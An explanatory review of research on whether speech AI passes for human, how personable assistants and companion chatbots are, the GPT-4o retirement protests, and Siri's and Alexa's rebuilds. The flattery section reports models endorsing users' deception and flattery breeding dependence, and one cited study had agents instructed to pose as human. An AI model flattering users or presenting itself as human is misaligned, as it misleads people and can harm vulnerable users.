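A synthetic voice can be very convincing in a short recording. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners identified AI voices as AI only about 60% of the time. They judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) used 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, and its listeners did worse than chance. They relied on hesitations, pauses and expressiveness, which synthesisers can now imitate.

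In a conversation, however, the delivery has to fit what came before. For *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) had actors improvise as customer-service staff, then had six commercial synthesisers speak the same lines. Listeners heard the customer, then the actor's reply and a synthetic version of it, in either order. They judged the synthetic voice more human in only 19% of comparisons.

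The side-by-side comparison made it harder for the synthesisers to pass as human, as it does for machines in a three-party Turing test. The actors were also responding to a customer, while the synthesisers had only a transcript of the line. The synthesisers could probably have done better with context and instructions about tone. But many chained systems also give the synthesiser only the text, and here the synthesisers had the advantage of words that a person had chosen.

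When Girard and colleagues asked another group which agent they would rather talk to, listeners chose the synthetic voice 36% of the time. One system, from the company Cartesia, reached 49%, level with the actors. Livelier changes of pitch made listeners more willing to talk to a voice without making it seem more human. Companies that want customers to like a voice therefore have limited reason to make it pass for a person.

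### The first speech-to-speech Turing test

In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whole conversations because the components can work well separately but fail when combined. They describe the study as the first Turing test of speech-to-speech systems, meaning AI that people talk to and that answers in speech. They recruited 28 speakers from ten countries and regions to talk with nine systems in a recording studio, in conversations of about 20 to 60 seconds each.

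The systems tended to announce that they were AI assistants, so the researchers tried three ways of starting a conversation. In some conversations, the speaker opened with an opinion, such as not understanding why people shower in the morning. In others, the researchers gave the system a role, such as the speaker's mother hearing about a bad exam result. In a third group, they also asked the system to talk as much like a human as possible. They used the same openings for every system.

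For comparison, the researchers gathered conversations between people, some from existing collections and some they recorded themselves. They also made conversations using synthetic voices for both speakers, with scripts adapted from human conversations or written by GPT-4o.

The test was an online game. In each round, a player listened to five recordings and decided whether the second speaker in each was a person or a machine. By 15 September 2025, 397 players had made 2,968 judgments. The table shows the success rate, which is the share of judgments in which players judged the second speaker to be a person.

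| Second speaker | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 86.7% | 70.0% |
| Nari (scripted synthetic speech) | 37.8% | – |
| Spark-TTS (scripted synthetic speech) | 25.6% | 36.6% |
| Kimi-K1.5 | 30.8% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4o | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.9% | – |
| Doubao-Pro 1.5 | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 20.0% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 13.3% |
| ChatGLM-4.5 | 11.8% | 9.6% |
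| Qwen3 | 6.7% | 16.4% |
| iFLYTEK-Spark | – | 14.0% |

No system came close to the score for people, which matters more in a two-party test like this one than the 50% pass mark Li and colleagues use. In Chinese, players judged the best system to be a person 23% of the time, compared with 70% for real people. By then, a well-prompted GPT-4.5 had already outscored real people in text.

The ranking of the systems is much less reliable. The researchers' figures by length of recording cover 967 judgments of machines, or about 60 for each system in each language. At a success rate of 20%, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 60), or about 5 percentage points, so a system with that true rate could easily score anywhere from 10% to 30% by luck. The true uncertainty is greater because players judged only nine recordings of each system in each language, so one unlucky conversation could make a system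 look bad.

The English score for people is also uncertain. Across both languages, players recognised people 70.3% of the time, almost exactly the Chinese figure. If 70.3% is a simple average of all the judgments, only a few per cent of them can have been in English. The machines scored so far below people that this hardly affects the overall result, but it makes the Chinese comparison more reliable than the English one.

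### Why the machines sounded like machines

To find out what revealed the systems as machines, Li and colleagues had 36 graduate students rate the conversations from 1 (machine-like) to 5 (human-like) on 18 dimensions, which were sorted into five groups.

- Meaning and habits of speech: consistent memory, logical coherence, correct pronunciation, switching between languages, vagueness, fillers such as "um", and metaphor or implied meaning.
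- Delivery: rhythm, intonation, stress, and sounds such as laughter or sighs.
- Traces of a body: breathing and other small noises, slight instability in pronunciation, and accent.
- Persona: flattery and excessive agreement, and a formal, written style.
- Emotion: feeling in the words, and feeling in the voice.

The systems scored close to people on memory, coherence and pronunciation. They did worse on rhythm, intonation and stress, rarely hesitated or breathed audibly, and showed little emotion, especially in the voice. They also agreed too readily and with more enthusiasm than most friends would. When a speaker mentioned planning five days in Korea, one system replied, "That's absolutely amazing—fantastic choice!"

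The scripted synthetic conversations support part of this diagnosis. They had words written to sound like casual speech, voices cloned from real speakers, and gaps of about 200 ms between turns. Players judged them to be human more often than they did most of the interactive systems, but much less often than real conversations. Better wording and timing therefore seem to help, but not enough to make up for an imperfect voice.

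The ratings are weaker evidence than they appear. Three experts reviewed them knowing which speakers were machines, which may have led them to hear those voices as more mechanical. They changed 29% of the scores, by an average of two points on the five-point scale. The high scores for memory also mean little, because remembering what somebody said 40 seconds ago is easy.

Off-the-shelf AI models judged correctly 45% of the time on average, compared with 73% for people. But a model that Li and colleagues trained on the 18 ratings was right 96% of the time. GPTZero likewise detected differences in written conversations that many people missed.

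### What the recordings left out

The machines failed to pass as human even though several features of the test made them harder to detect. Players only listened to these conversations, so they could not test a suspicion by interrupting, whispering or asking the speaker to sing. The researchers evened out the silences between turns, which removed the most obvious sign of a slow system. They also left out many human conversations with interruptions, because the machines could not produce anything similar, and discarded recordings in which a system admitted to being an AI, replied in the wrong language or became aggressive.

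Other features of the test put the systems at a disadvantage. The prompts were simple, and a good persona prompt had made a large difference in the text tests. The systems were also ordinary commercial products trained to be helpful assistants. The test took place before the release of GPT-Live and the other voice models of 2026. Players who knew more about AI did better (79% correct for the most familiar group, 64% for the least), so a newer system might also face more experienced judges.

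### Live conversation

The closest thing to a live follow-up is a study by Barrington and colleagues, published in June 2026. They put 200 people on video calls with AI agents that had synthetic faces and voices and were instructed to present themselves as human. The participants did not know beforehand that they would be talking to an AI. Afterwards, 80.5% said they had realised it within ten seconds, and 1% said they had never realised it.

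The machines appear to have done worse here than in the speech test, but much of the difference may come from their faces. Participants most often said that unnatural movement had given the agent away, followed by tone of voice. Delay made up only 6.6% of the clues they gave, although the agents took nearly four seconds to reply on average. The question revealed that the agent was an AI, because participants also had to say how long they had taken to realise it. No participant talked to a real person, so the study can't show how many would have mistaken one for an AI.

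The agents were chains of separate models, some with language models as old as GPT-4o, so the study provides little evidence about a full-duplex system heard over the telephone. Nobody appears to have published a live, speech-only Turing test of GPT-Live or its rivals. The best evidence so far is that speech-to-speech systems are much worse than text models at passing for human. The gap may have narrowed since September 2025, because full duplex addresses the slow replies and rigid turns. But the study of crying callers and similar cases suggests that a system can reply quickly and still miss what is obvious from the speaker's voice.

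## Do people find AI assistants personable?

Listeners can usually tell that a speech-to-speech system is a machine, but they may enjoy talking to it anyway. Companies began giving assistants a character long before the assistants could hold a conversation.

### From scripted wit to trained character

According to HuffPost, Siri's co-founder Dag Kittlaus and the designer Harry Saddler made up a backstory and an attitude for the assistant. They wanted it to be "otherworldly" and "vaguely aware of popular culture", with a "dry wit". When a user asked about gyms, the original 2010 app replied, "Yeah, your grip feels weak." Its vocabulary also included a swear word, which Apple later removed. The founders hoped to offer "packs" that would make Siri sweeter or sassier, and perhaps one day to have it imitate the user's way of talking.

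Microsoft made Cortana chatty, hoping users would tell it more about their tastes and schedules. A Microsoft marketing director explained in *Talking technology is becoming ubiquitous* (2014) that people keep talking to a machine as they would to a person if it answers like one. If a user asked whether it liked the Vikings, an American football team, Cortana said, "Y'know, with questions like that, I don't form opinions." Honeywell, by contrast, gave its talking thermostat a mechanical voice because customers "wanted the device to be a device".

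A language model can stay in character on any subject, while a scripted assistant can't once the user says something its writers didn't expect. Developers shape a model's character mainly through training. Anthropic described its method in a June 2024 post called *Claude's Character*. It started with a list of traits it wanted its model Claude to have, such as curiosity and open-mindedness, and then took four steps.

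1. Claude wrote messages that a user might send and that had some bearing on a trait, such as questions about its values.
2. Claude read the list of traits and wrote several replies to each message that fitted them.
3. Claude ranked its own replies by how well they matched the character.
4. Anthropic trained a second model on these rankings and used it to train Claude, much as OpenAI used a reward model to train ChatGPT.

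Researchers checked how each trait changed Claude's behaviour, but nobody rated the replies by hand. The method therefore trains Claude towards a character that the company has chosen, which may not be the one users like best. OpenAI seems to give more weight to users' reactions. It says that comments on the warmth of an older model, GPT-4o, "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Its *Model Release Notes* describe a later update, GPT-5.3 Instant, as an attempt to improve tone and conversational flow, which standard tests of ability often miss.

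ChatGPT users can now choose a base style and tone (Fortune, 2026), which is close to what Siri's founders had in mind. They can also write custom instructions, which work like a persona prompt.

### Sympathy from a machine

Psychologists have tested one part of being personable, responding to someone's feelings, by comparing replies from AI and from people. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one reply from a person and one from GPT-4. Participants rated how compassionate each reply was on a five-point scale and picked the better one.

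In two of the four experiments, the researchers told half the participants which reply a person had written. The human replies came from members of the public selected for their compassionate writing, or from trained crisis-line volunteers.

| Human writers | Source of replies | AI's lead in compassion (points) | Share of choices for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected members of the public | Hidden | 0.65 | 68% |
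| Selected members of the public | Disclosed | 0.27 | 57% |
| Crisis-line volunteers | Hidden | 0.83 | 74% |
| Crisis-line volunteers | Disclosed | 0.38 | 62% |

Disclosure cut the AI's lead by more than half but did not remove it. The comparison with experts is less impressive than it sounds, because crisis-line volunteers train to help people by telephone, where they can listen and ask questions, while in this study five of them each wrote a single reply to a stranger's story. The raters were also bystanders, not the people in trouble.

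Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, addressed the last problem. In three studies, participants imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died, and chose whether to get a reply from a person or from AI. In a fourth, 148 people each described six experiences of their own, and the researchers obtained replies to at most two of these from the sources the participants had chosen.

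Participants chose a person over the AI between 57% and 62% of the time, but they rated the AI's replies as more empathetic and said those replies made them feel more heard. The AI's lead depended on the human replies it was compared with. On a seven-point scale, it was 0.89 points against ordinary replies by student research assistants, and 0.18 for empathy against replies that researchers had picked for their quality or that crisis responders had written. When participants described their own experiences, the lead was 0.26. People rated only the replies they had asked for, and in the fourth study they may have sent the AI the situations they found easier to share with a machine.

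The preference for a human source is fairly mild, and about a quarter of participants in the first and fourth studies chose AI most of the time. But the human replies came from strangers. Most people who want sympathy would go to a friend, and neither study compared AI replies with a friend's. AI replies also had no reliable advantage over good human replies in how authentic they seemed or how connected participants felt to the writer.

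Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) studied connection in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. They had 492 students in Germany spend about 15 minutes exchanging answers to personal questions with an online partner. The partner's answers had been prepared in advance, some by real students and others by PaLM 2, a Google language model, which had invented six student characters. Participants then rated how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, each with more overlap than the last.

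Participants who answered intimate questions and believed they were talking to a person felt closer to the AI's characters (4.48) than to the real students (3.85). In small talk, the real students scored higher, though the difference could have been due to chance. Among those who answered the intimate questions, closeness averaged 4.17 for partners labelled as human and 3.72 for partners labelled as AI. Closeness rose by about a point during the exchange even when the partner was labelled as AI.

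The AI seems to have done well because its characters revealed more about their feelings and relationships. These were invented, so an honest assistant couldn't copy the technique. All the answers were prepared in advance, so no partner could respond to what a participant had said. The experiment shows how easily people warm to a partner who confides in them, but it couldn't test whether an AI is attentive.

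### A month of daily conversation

A single kind message is a weak test of an assistant that people use every day. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

Kirk and colleagues controlled how warm the AI was by changing its internal calculations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. They found a direction in those numbers, v, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user by telling jokes, claiming to have feelings, sharing confidences and showing interest. During each conversation, they replaced the model's numbers, h, with h + λv. With λ = 0 the model, Llama-3.1-70B, behaved normally. With λ = 1 it was very warm, and with λ = −1 it was cold and formal. Participants couldn't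 change the model's assigned manner by talking to it, as they might have if a prompt had set that manner.

People liked moderate warmth (λ of about 0.5) best and found the warmest version off-putting. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the warm versions 5.4 points more likeable than the cold ones and 7.4 points more engaging, but no more helpful. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 had a warmth of about 0.28, so commercial assistants were already fairly close to the level people liked most.

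In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had fallen to 4 points. The warm versions' rating fell by 0.17 points per session while the cold versions' rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people growing to like the colder AI. Overall, about 59% of participants came to like their AI more over the month and 41% came to like it less.

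Participants grew more attached to the AI, becoming sadder each week about conversations ending, especially if they had a warm version, although they felt less and less understood. Some 23% came to like the AI less while growing sadder about conversations ending, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm AI instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. At the end, 44% said goodbye to the AI when they could have just left.

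Participants noticed when the AI could draw on their earlier chats, but they didn't find it any more likeable or engaging. This counts against the assumption, common since the film *Her*, that knowing its user makes an assistant good company. However, four weeks of short chats, half of them about politics, may have contained little worth remembering, and a newer model might have made better use of the earlier chats.

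A warm AI slightly improved people's mood immediately after a conversation. After a month, it had no measurable effect on their emotional health or loneliness compared with a cold AI. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of 0.05 standard deviations either way, so the trial was large enough to detect even a small average effect.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had run a similar trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. After the researchers adjusted for time spent using the chatbot, people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally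 dependent on it than people who typed. These advantages shrank or disappeared with heavy use.

Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day finished the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how long to chat, and although the researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, a bad month might well have made someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was better or worse than not using one. The average participant chatted for 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers had asked for, so most people evidently did not find ChatGPT hard to stop using.

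### Companions by choice

People who seek out an AI companion behave differently from paid volunteers. Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters, including friends, mentors and romantic partners. Fang and colleagues cite estimates that the service handled 20,000 queries a second, about a fifth of Google Search's volume, and that people spent about four times as long with AI companions as with assistants like ChatGPT.

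Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Three-quarters of those 439 (331 people) were still using it, and the number of them who described some form of companionship had risen from 173 to 217. A companion can evidently remain appealing to some people for much longer than a month, though users who had lost interest were probably less likely to answer the second survey.

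More intense chatbot use went with lower wellbeing, apparently because heavy users spent less time with other people. Users one standard deviation above average in intensity spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person, and each standard deviation of in-person time went with about 0.14 standard deviations more wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives a difference in wellbeing of only about 0.02 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues measured social contact and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so unhappy people may instead have withdrawn from others and turned to the chatbot.

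### The protests over GPT-4o

The most public evidence that people can grow fond of a general assistant is the protest that followed OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o. The model had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying customers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% complained about losing something the user relied on for work. One user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter", and compared GPT-5 to clever people with bad manners. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) described the lost model as "like a friend of my heart". Users of the companion apps Replika and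 Soulmate had grieved in similar terms when those services changed or closed, but GPT-4o was an all-purpose assistant that also wrote code and summarised reports.

OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, despite a petition with more than 21,000 signatures (Small, 2026). By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose it on a given day, or roughly 100,000 people by Fortune's estimate. That figure understates its appeal, since most users didn't pay and so couldn't select it. The posts, however, make the attachment look more widespread than it was. Those Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, all of which had joined a campaign.

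Some of the anger was about how OpenAI had handled the change. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, studied 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and found many complaints about the company's decisions as well as about the loss of a familiar character. From September 2025, for example, ChatGPT could switch away from the model the user had picked in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation. An assistant that is replaced whenever a conversation turns serious is not very personable, even if the replacement gives safer advice.

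*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several GPT models, disputes the claim that GPT-4o's successors lost empathy. It suggests the protest was grief over a broken attachment rather than a sound judgement of what the new models could do. The paper and the protesters may both be partly right. GPT-4o's consistent character was part of what made it good company, so a successor with a different character could be just as empathetic and still not be a good replacement.

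### Flattery

GPT-4o's critics said it was popular because it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 because it had made the model too flattering. The August protests were about the corrected model, so that update can't fully explain its popularity, but milder flattery is common. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody.

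The same work included experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Participants rated flattering replies as higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. The flattery also left them less inclined to act considerately towards others. People may therefore rate an assistant's advice highly because it takes their side.

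This objection has less force against the studies of sympathy, because a reply to someone who has found their father dead can comfort them without flattering them or endorsing anything they did. Still, developers may find it hard to add warmth without adding flattery. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), researchers trained models on sample answers rewritten to be warmer. The rewriting instructions asked for reassurance, validation and a friendly tone, but also said to preserve every factual detail. The models still became less reliable and more inclined to agree with users. A friend who is good company must also be able to tell you they think you're wrong, and users' ratings after one conversation are a poor way to train a model to do that.

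### Vulnerable users

An average effect near zero can hide serious harm to a few people. The Decoder reported that the Human Line Project, a support group, had gathered about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most involving GPT-4o. These cases don't show that GPT-4o was more dangerous than other models, because it was the default model for most ChatGPT users for over a year. But several families have brought wrongful-death suits that name it, and lawyers for the victims allege that OpenAI prioritized long conversations over safety.

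The small average effects in the trials don't rebut the allegation against companion chatbots, because the trials were carefully supervised and used ordinary adults. Defenders can also point to lonely people who value the chatbots, but that doesn't rebut it either. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, reports that dependence and withdrawal from other people have been documented in some groups of users, but that there is no reliable estimate of how common they are. It describes the evidence that companions relieve loneliness as still emerging. The evidence is stronger for chatbots that deliver a structured therapy, but that is a much narrower job than being good company.

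Character.AI became the best-known case. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its characters, and other families later sued too. In November 2025 the company stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats. Once valued at more than $1 billion, it went bankrupt in 2026.

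## What became of Siri, Cortana and Alexa?

People grew fond mainly of ChatGPT and the companion apps. Siri and Cortana, the assistants forecasters had in mind in the 2010s, changed much more slowly, and Cortana did not last long enough to benefit from language models.

### Siri stalls and Cortana ends

Norman Winarsky, who had called Siri "real artificial intelligence" in 2011, was disappointed by 2018. "Surprise and delight is kind of missing right now," he told Quartz, as quoted in Slashdot's *Siri Co-founder is Surprised By How Much Siri Still Can't Do* (2018). Before Apple bought Siri, its founders had planned a concierge for travel and entertainment. If an airline cancelled a flight, Siri would start searching for another before the passenger took out their phone, and if there was none, it would have a hotel room ready to book. It would learn to do this small job flawlessly before moving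 on to related ones. Apple instead gave it a much wider range of jobs from the start.

One reader who commented on the interview had asked Siri to call someone, giving the person's surname. Siri found two contacts and asked which one to call. When the reader gave a name, Siri asked what to do with that person. The reader answered "Call her", and Siri ran a web search. The reader pointed out that text adventure games of the 1980s could keep track of a question they had just asked.

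Microsoft gave up on Cortana in 2023 and put its effort into Copilot, an assistant built on OpenAI's language models. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft is Shutting Down Cortana, and Apple Should Do the Same* (2023), the Cortana app for Windows had gone two years without a new feature when Microsoft updated it that August to tell users it was phasing the app out.

The article, which first appeared on the news site 9to5Mac, urged Apple to drop Siri too. Some Apple employees complained of "organizational dysfunction and a lack of ambition" and said that Siri's old technology would take a lot of work to improve. But people still relied on Siri for small tasks. One Slashdot reader objected that their spouse used it as an oven timer.

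By then, an iPhone owner could open ChatGPT and talk about a fear of flying for as long as they liked. Siri, on the same phone, was still what Pixel Envy's *Sorry Siri* called "a fairly standard command-and-control system", and users could find its limits only by asking for things it couldn't do. The gap between the two lasted three years and nine months, from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 until September 2026.

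### Two years of delays

Apple promised a new Siri at its developer conference in June 2024. According to Macworld's *Apple’s new Siri doesn’t feel very new* (2026), the assistant was supposed to search the user's messages, emails and other personal data, and hold rich, natural conversations. Apple advertised these features as a reason to buy the iPhone 16 Pro.

What arrived that autumn, with iOS 18.1, was a modest improvement. Siri got a glowing animation, accepted typed requests and kept listening after it answered, so that users could continue a conversation, according to Tom's Guide's *I just tested new Siri vs Old Siri*. Apple moved the larger changes from iOS 18 to iOS 18.4. In March 2025 it postponed them again, as TidBITS's *Apple Delays More Personalized Siri* (2025) reported, and commentators took the new date to be 2026. Apple later settled a class-action lawsuit over its marketing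 of the missing features, according to Thurrott's *What If Siri … Just Worked?*

In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple would base its next models on Google's Gemini. Accounts of Gemini's role in Siri differ slightly. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) says that Apple used Gemini models to train its own. Bhutani (2026), in *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini*, says that Siri's cloud model runs on Gemini's technology but is not Gemini itself. Both can be true if Apple derived its larger model from Google's.

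Apple announced the result, Siri AI, on 8 June 2026. Its press release credits "Apple Foundation Models" and doesn't mention Google. Apple (2026) promised "natural back-and-forth conversation" and said users could follow up almost any answer with more questions. A new Siri app saves past conversations and syncs them across the user's devices. Most of Apple's examples were still practical tasks, such as finding a hotel confirmation number in an old email or working out what to bring to a potluck dinner. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, described an assistant for finding information and getting things done, a much narrower role than Samantha has in *Her*.

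To explain the delay, Mike Rockwell, who took charge of Siri in 2025, told reporters that Apple "tore [Siri] to the ground" and rebuilt it, according to *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long* (Christoffel, 2026). Federighi had said in interviews a year earlier that Apple had a first version working in 2024, but it wasn't reliable enough, and the company concluded that it needed a different design.

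### Who can use the new Siri

Siri AI came out with iOS 27 on 14 September 2026, as a beta in English. Apple promised French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish for October, and according to its news page, more languages arrived on 26 October.

Many iPhone owners still can't use the new Siri. MacRumors' *Reminder* (2026) explained that at its release, users had to join a waiting list and needed an iPhone 15 Pro or newer, although iOS 27 itself runs on phones as old as the iPhone 11. When Apple announced the most expressive voices, whose pace and liveliness users can adjust, the only phones it listed for them were the iPhone Air and the two iPhone 17 Pro models.

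Siri AI is waiting for regulatory approval in China. In the European Union, it works on Macs and the Vision Pro headset but not on iPhones or iPads, because of a dispute over the Digital Markets Act, which requires large technology companies to open their platforms to competitors. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) argues that the law, as regulators read it, would force the company to let any rival assistant read users' private data and control their apps. Apple offered to build a go-between that would give rivals safer access, and to phase it in over 18 months while Siri AI was already available.

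The European Commission refused. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the decision not to launch was "Apple's and Apple's alone", and the Commission regards the 18 months as an exemption that would give Apple a head start, as Il Sole 24 Ore reported. According to a Bloomberg report summarised in *Siri AI* (Aymeric, 2026), European iPhones will not get the assistant before spring 2027, and Apple has knowingly used its absence to put pressure on Brussels.

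### What reviewers found when they talked to it

The new Siri can usually follow a conversation from one request to the next, which the old one did badly. A reviewer spent about two weeks comparing the test version with the old Siri for Techlicious' *Is the New Siri Really Better?* The reviewer turned on a 7:30 alarm, asked what other alarms there were around that time, and then said to turn those on too. Siri understood which alarms the reviewer meant. When it gave the wrong payment as the most recent one, the reviewer told it so and it found the right one. It also answered a question about a World Cup match and a follow-up about how many red cards there had been.

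*I spent a week with Siri AI* was less favorable. It found that the beta "stumbles a lot with follow up questions" and lacked the fluid, continuous conversation of Meta AI or Gemini Live, Google's mode for spoken conversation. The two reviewers may have used different versions, and they certainly used different standards. One compared the new Siri with the old one, which was a low standard, and the other compared it with assistants such as Gemini Live, which is designed for long spoken exchanges.

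Siri also fails to find some past calls and reminders. The Techlicious reviewer asked when a certain contact had last called, and Siri said there was no record of any call, although there had been several in recent weeks. It couldn't find completed reminders either. But it said so when it couldn't find something, and the reviewer never caught it making up an answer.

Reviewers were more impressed by how it carried out tasks. Bhutani asked Siri AI and Gemini to find a restaurant that an acquaintance had recommended in a message, check whether it would be open, and draft an invitation to lunch. Siri managed this with little trouble. Gemini never found the message, despite five minutes of frustrating back-and-forth. Apple lets Siri search an index of the phone's messages and emails, which gives it an advantage in a test like this, so the result is weak evidence of which assistant is better to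 talk to.

The same is true of the largest test, in which the technology writer David Pogue tried 125 requests and came away impressed, according to Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*. A long list of requests is a good test of breadth, which was the old Siri's great weakness. But an assistant could give 125 good answers and still seem dull or forgetful in a long conversation.

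Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* (2026) repeated the requests from a demonstration that Siri's founders gave in 2010, before Apple owned it. The first test version of Siri AI found a romantic Italian restaurant near the writer's office, a request that Apple's earlier versions had always got wrong. It understood "how about San Francisco?" as a follow-up to a question about local events that weekend, and gave directions home in response to "Take me drunk I'm home". But it could not book a table and suggested phoning the restaurant. The writer judged it better than any Siri that Apple had released and "almost as good as the original 2010 demo". The founders had picked requests that their program handled well, and the original Siri could not have discussed most other subjects at all.

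A writer for The Verge called Siri AI "quite curt" and meant it as a compliment, since cheerful, wordy chatbots have led some users to become extremely attached to them. Apple seems to have decided against competing for users' affection. In the British trial of daily conversation, people liked a moderately warm AI best, so a curt Siri may be less likeable than a warmer one, though it may suit people who want answers rather than companionship. *The New Siri AI* found the beta good enough to replace other chatbots for everyday questions, mainly because it was quicker to summon.

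### Alexa and Google Assistant

Apple was slower than its rivals, but by less than its critics suggest. Amazon demonstrated an Alexa based on a language model in September 2023 and announced the finished product, Alexa+, in February 2025, at $19.99 a month or free for Prime members. A month later, Amazon had still not released Alexa+, according to a CNBC passage quoted in Wisconsin School of Business' *Siri's Growing Pains*. Amazon then admitted users gradually and opened Alexa+ to everyone in the United States in early 2026.

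Google already had its own capable language model and chose to replace its old assistant instead of rebuilding it. In March 2025 it said Gemini would replace Google Assistant on most phones by the end of the year. In December it put off completing the switch until 2026.

### Why did the products lag so far behind?

Old code is the best-documented cause of Siri's delay, because Apple's critics and managers agree about it. Employees were complaining about Siri's outdated technology in 2023, and Rockwell says Apple had to tear it down. Engineers who keep an intent-based system alongside a language model must decide which one handles each request and make sure existing features such as timers still work.

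Unreliability is also a documented cause, based on Federighi's account. A user can ignore a bad sentence from a chatbot but can't take back a message that an assistant has sent to the wrong person. Errors also accumulate over a task, as they do over a conversation. If a task like Bhutani's lunch invitation takes four steps and each works 95% of the time, the whole task will succeed only 81% of the time. CNBC reported in 2025 that all consumer voice assistants gave wrong answers and had trouble carrying out tasks.

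Errors matter more when an assistant has a huge number of users. Apple said in 2024 that Siri received 1.5 billion requests a day. If one in 10,000 went badly wrong, there would be 150,000 serious errors a day. Winarsky blamed scale in 2018, saying that hard problems "get harder yet" for a company with up to a billion users, and that Apple was "probably looking for a level of perfection they can't get". He had left Siri's development to Apple years before, so this was an informed guess. OpenAI had more freedom because it released ChatGPT as a research preview and had no existing users to let down.

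Language models also cost more to run than the old classifiers and scripts. At an assumed tenth of a cent per request, 1.5 billion requests a day would cost about $550 million a year. 9to5Mac reported that Apple limits use of some features because they depend on powerful models on its servers, and that most subscribers to its iCloud+ storage service get higher limits. Cost therefore affects how Apple offers the new Siri. It may also have delayed the release, but that is only an inference.

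Privacy's role is harder to judge. Apple says that Siri AI does some of its work on the device and sends the rest to servers that don't store personal data or let Apple see it. This must have made the engineering harder, and a model that runs on a phone has to be small, which helps explain why older iPhones can't use it. Apple also cites privacy as its reason for keeping Siri AI off European iPhones, though it has a commercial interest in that argument. No one at Apple has publicly blamed privacy for the delay between 2024 and 2026.

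Amazon's experience suggests that Apple's privacy requirements were not the main cause of Siri's delay. Alexa has always sent most of what people say to Amazon's servers, so Amazon did not have to fit a model onto a phone or build a new kind of private cloud. It still needed more than two years to get from a demonstration to a general release in one country. Alexa and Siri both relied on a large system of hand-built commands, and millions of people expected their lights and timers to keep working while Amazon and Apple replaced those systems.

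## How closely can AI simulate particular people and populations?

Siri AI and Alexa+ talk as themselves, but Kurzweil also hoped for software that would talk as somebody else, such as an avatar of a dead person. Simulating people can mean several things. A pollster wants a population's averages, such as the share of Spaniards who trust the courts. A psychologist may want to know how one particular person would answer a question. Somebody who misses a dead friend wants to talk to a simulation with the friend's jokes, opinions and memories.

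Averages are the easiest to get right because errors about individuals cancel out. A model that makes one Spaniard too trusting and another too suspicious can still get Spain's average level of trust right.

### People in general

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that predicts how different groups answer survey questions, without using interviews or records of individuals. The paper measures error as the share of responses that would have to change for the prediction to match the real result. If the model predicts 60% yes and 40% no, and the real split is 55% to 45%, the error is 5%.

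The model's average error was 4.5% on new questions from families of surveys it had trained on. Assuming that each group answered like the whole country would have given an error of only 5.6%. Predicting which way a group differs from others is harder. The model was correct 84% of the time, and Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Opus 5 was correct 83% of the time after seeing only a few examples.

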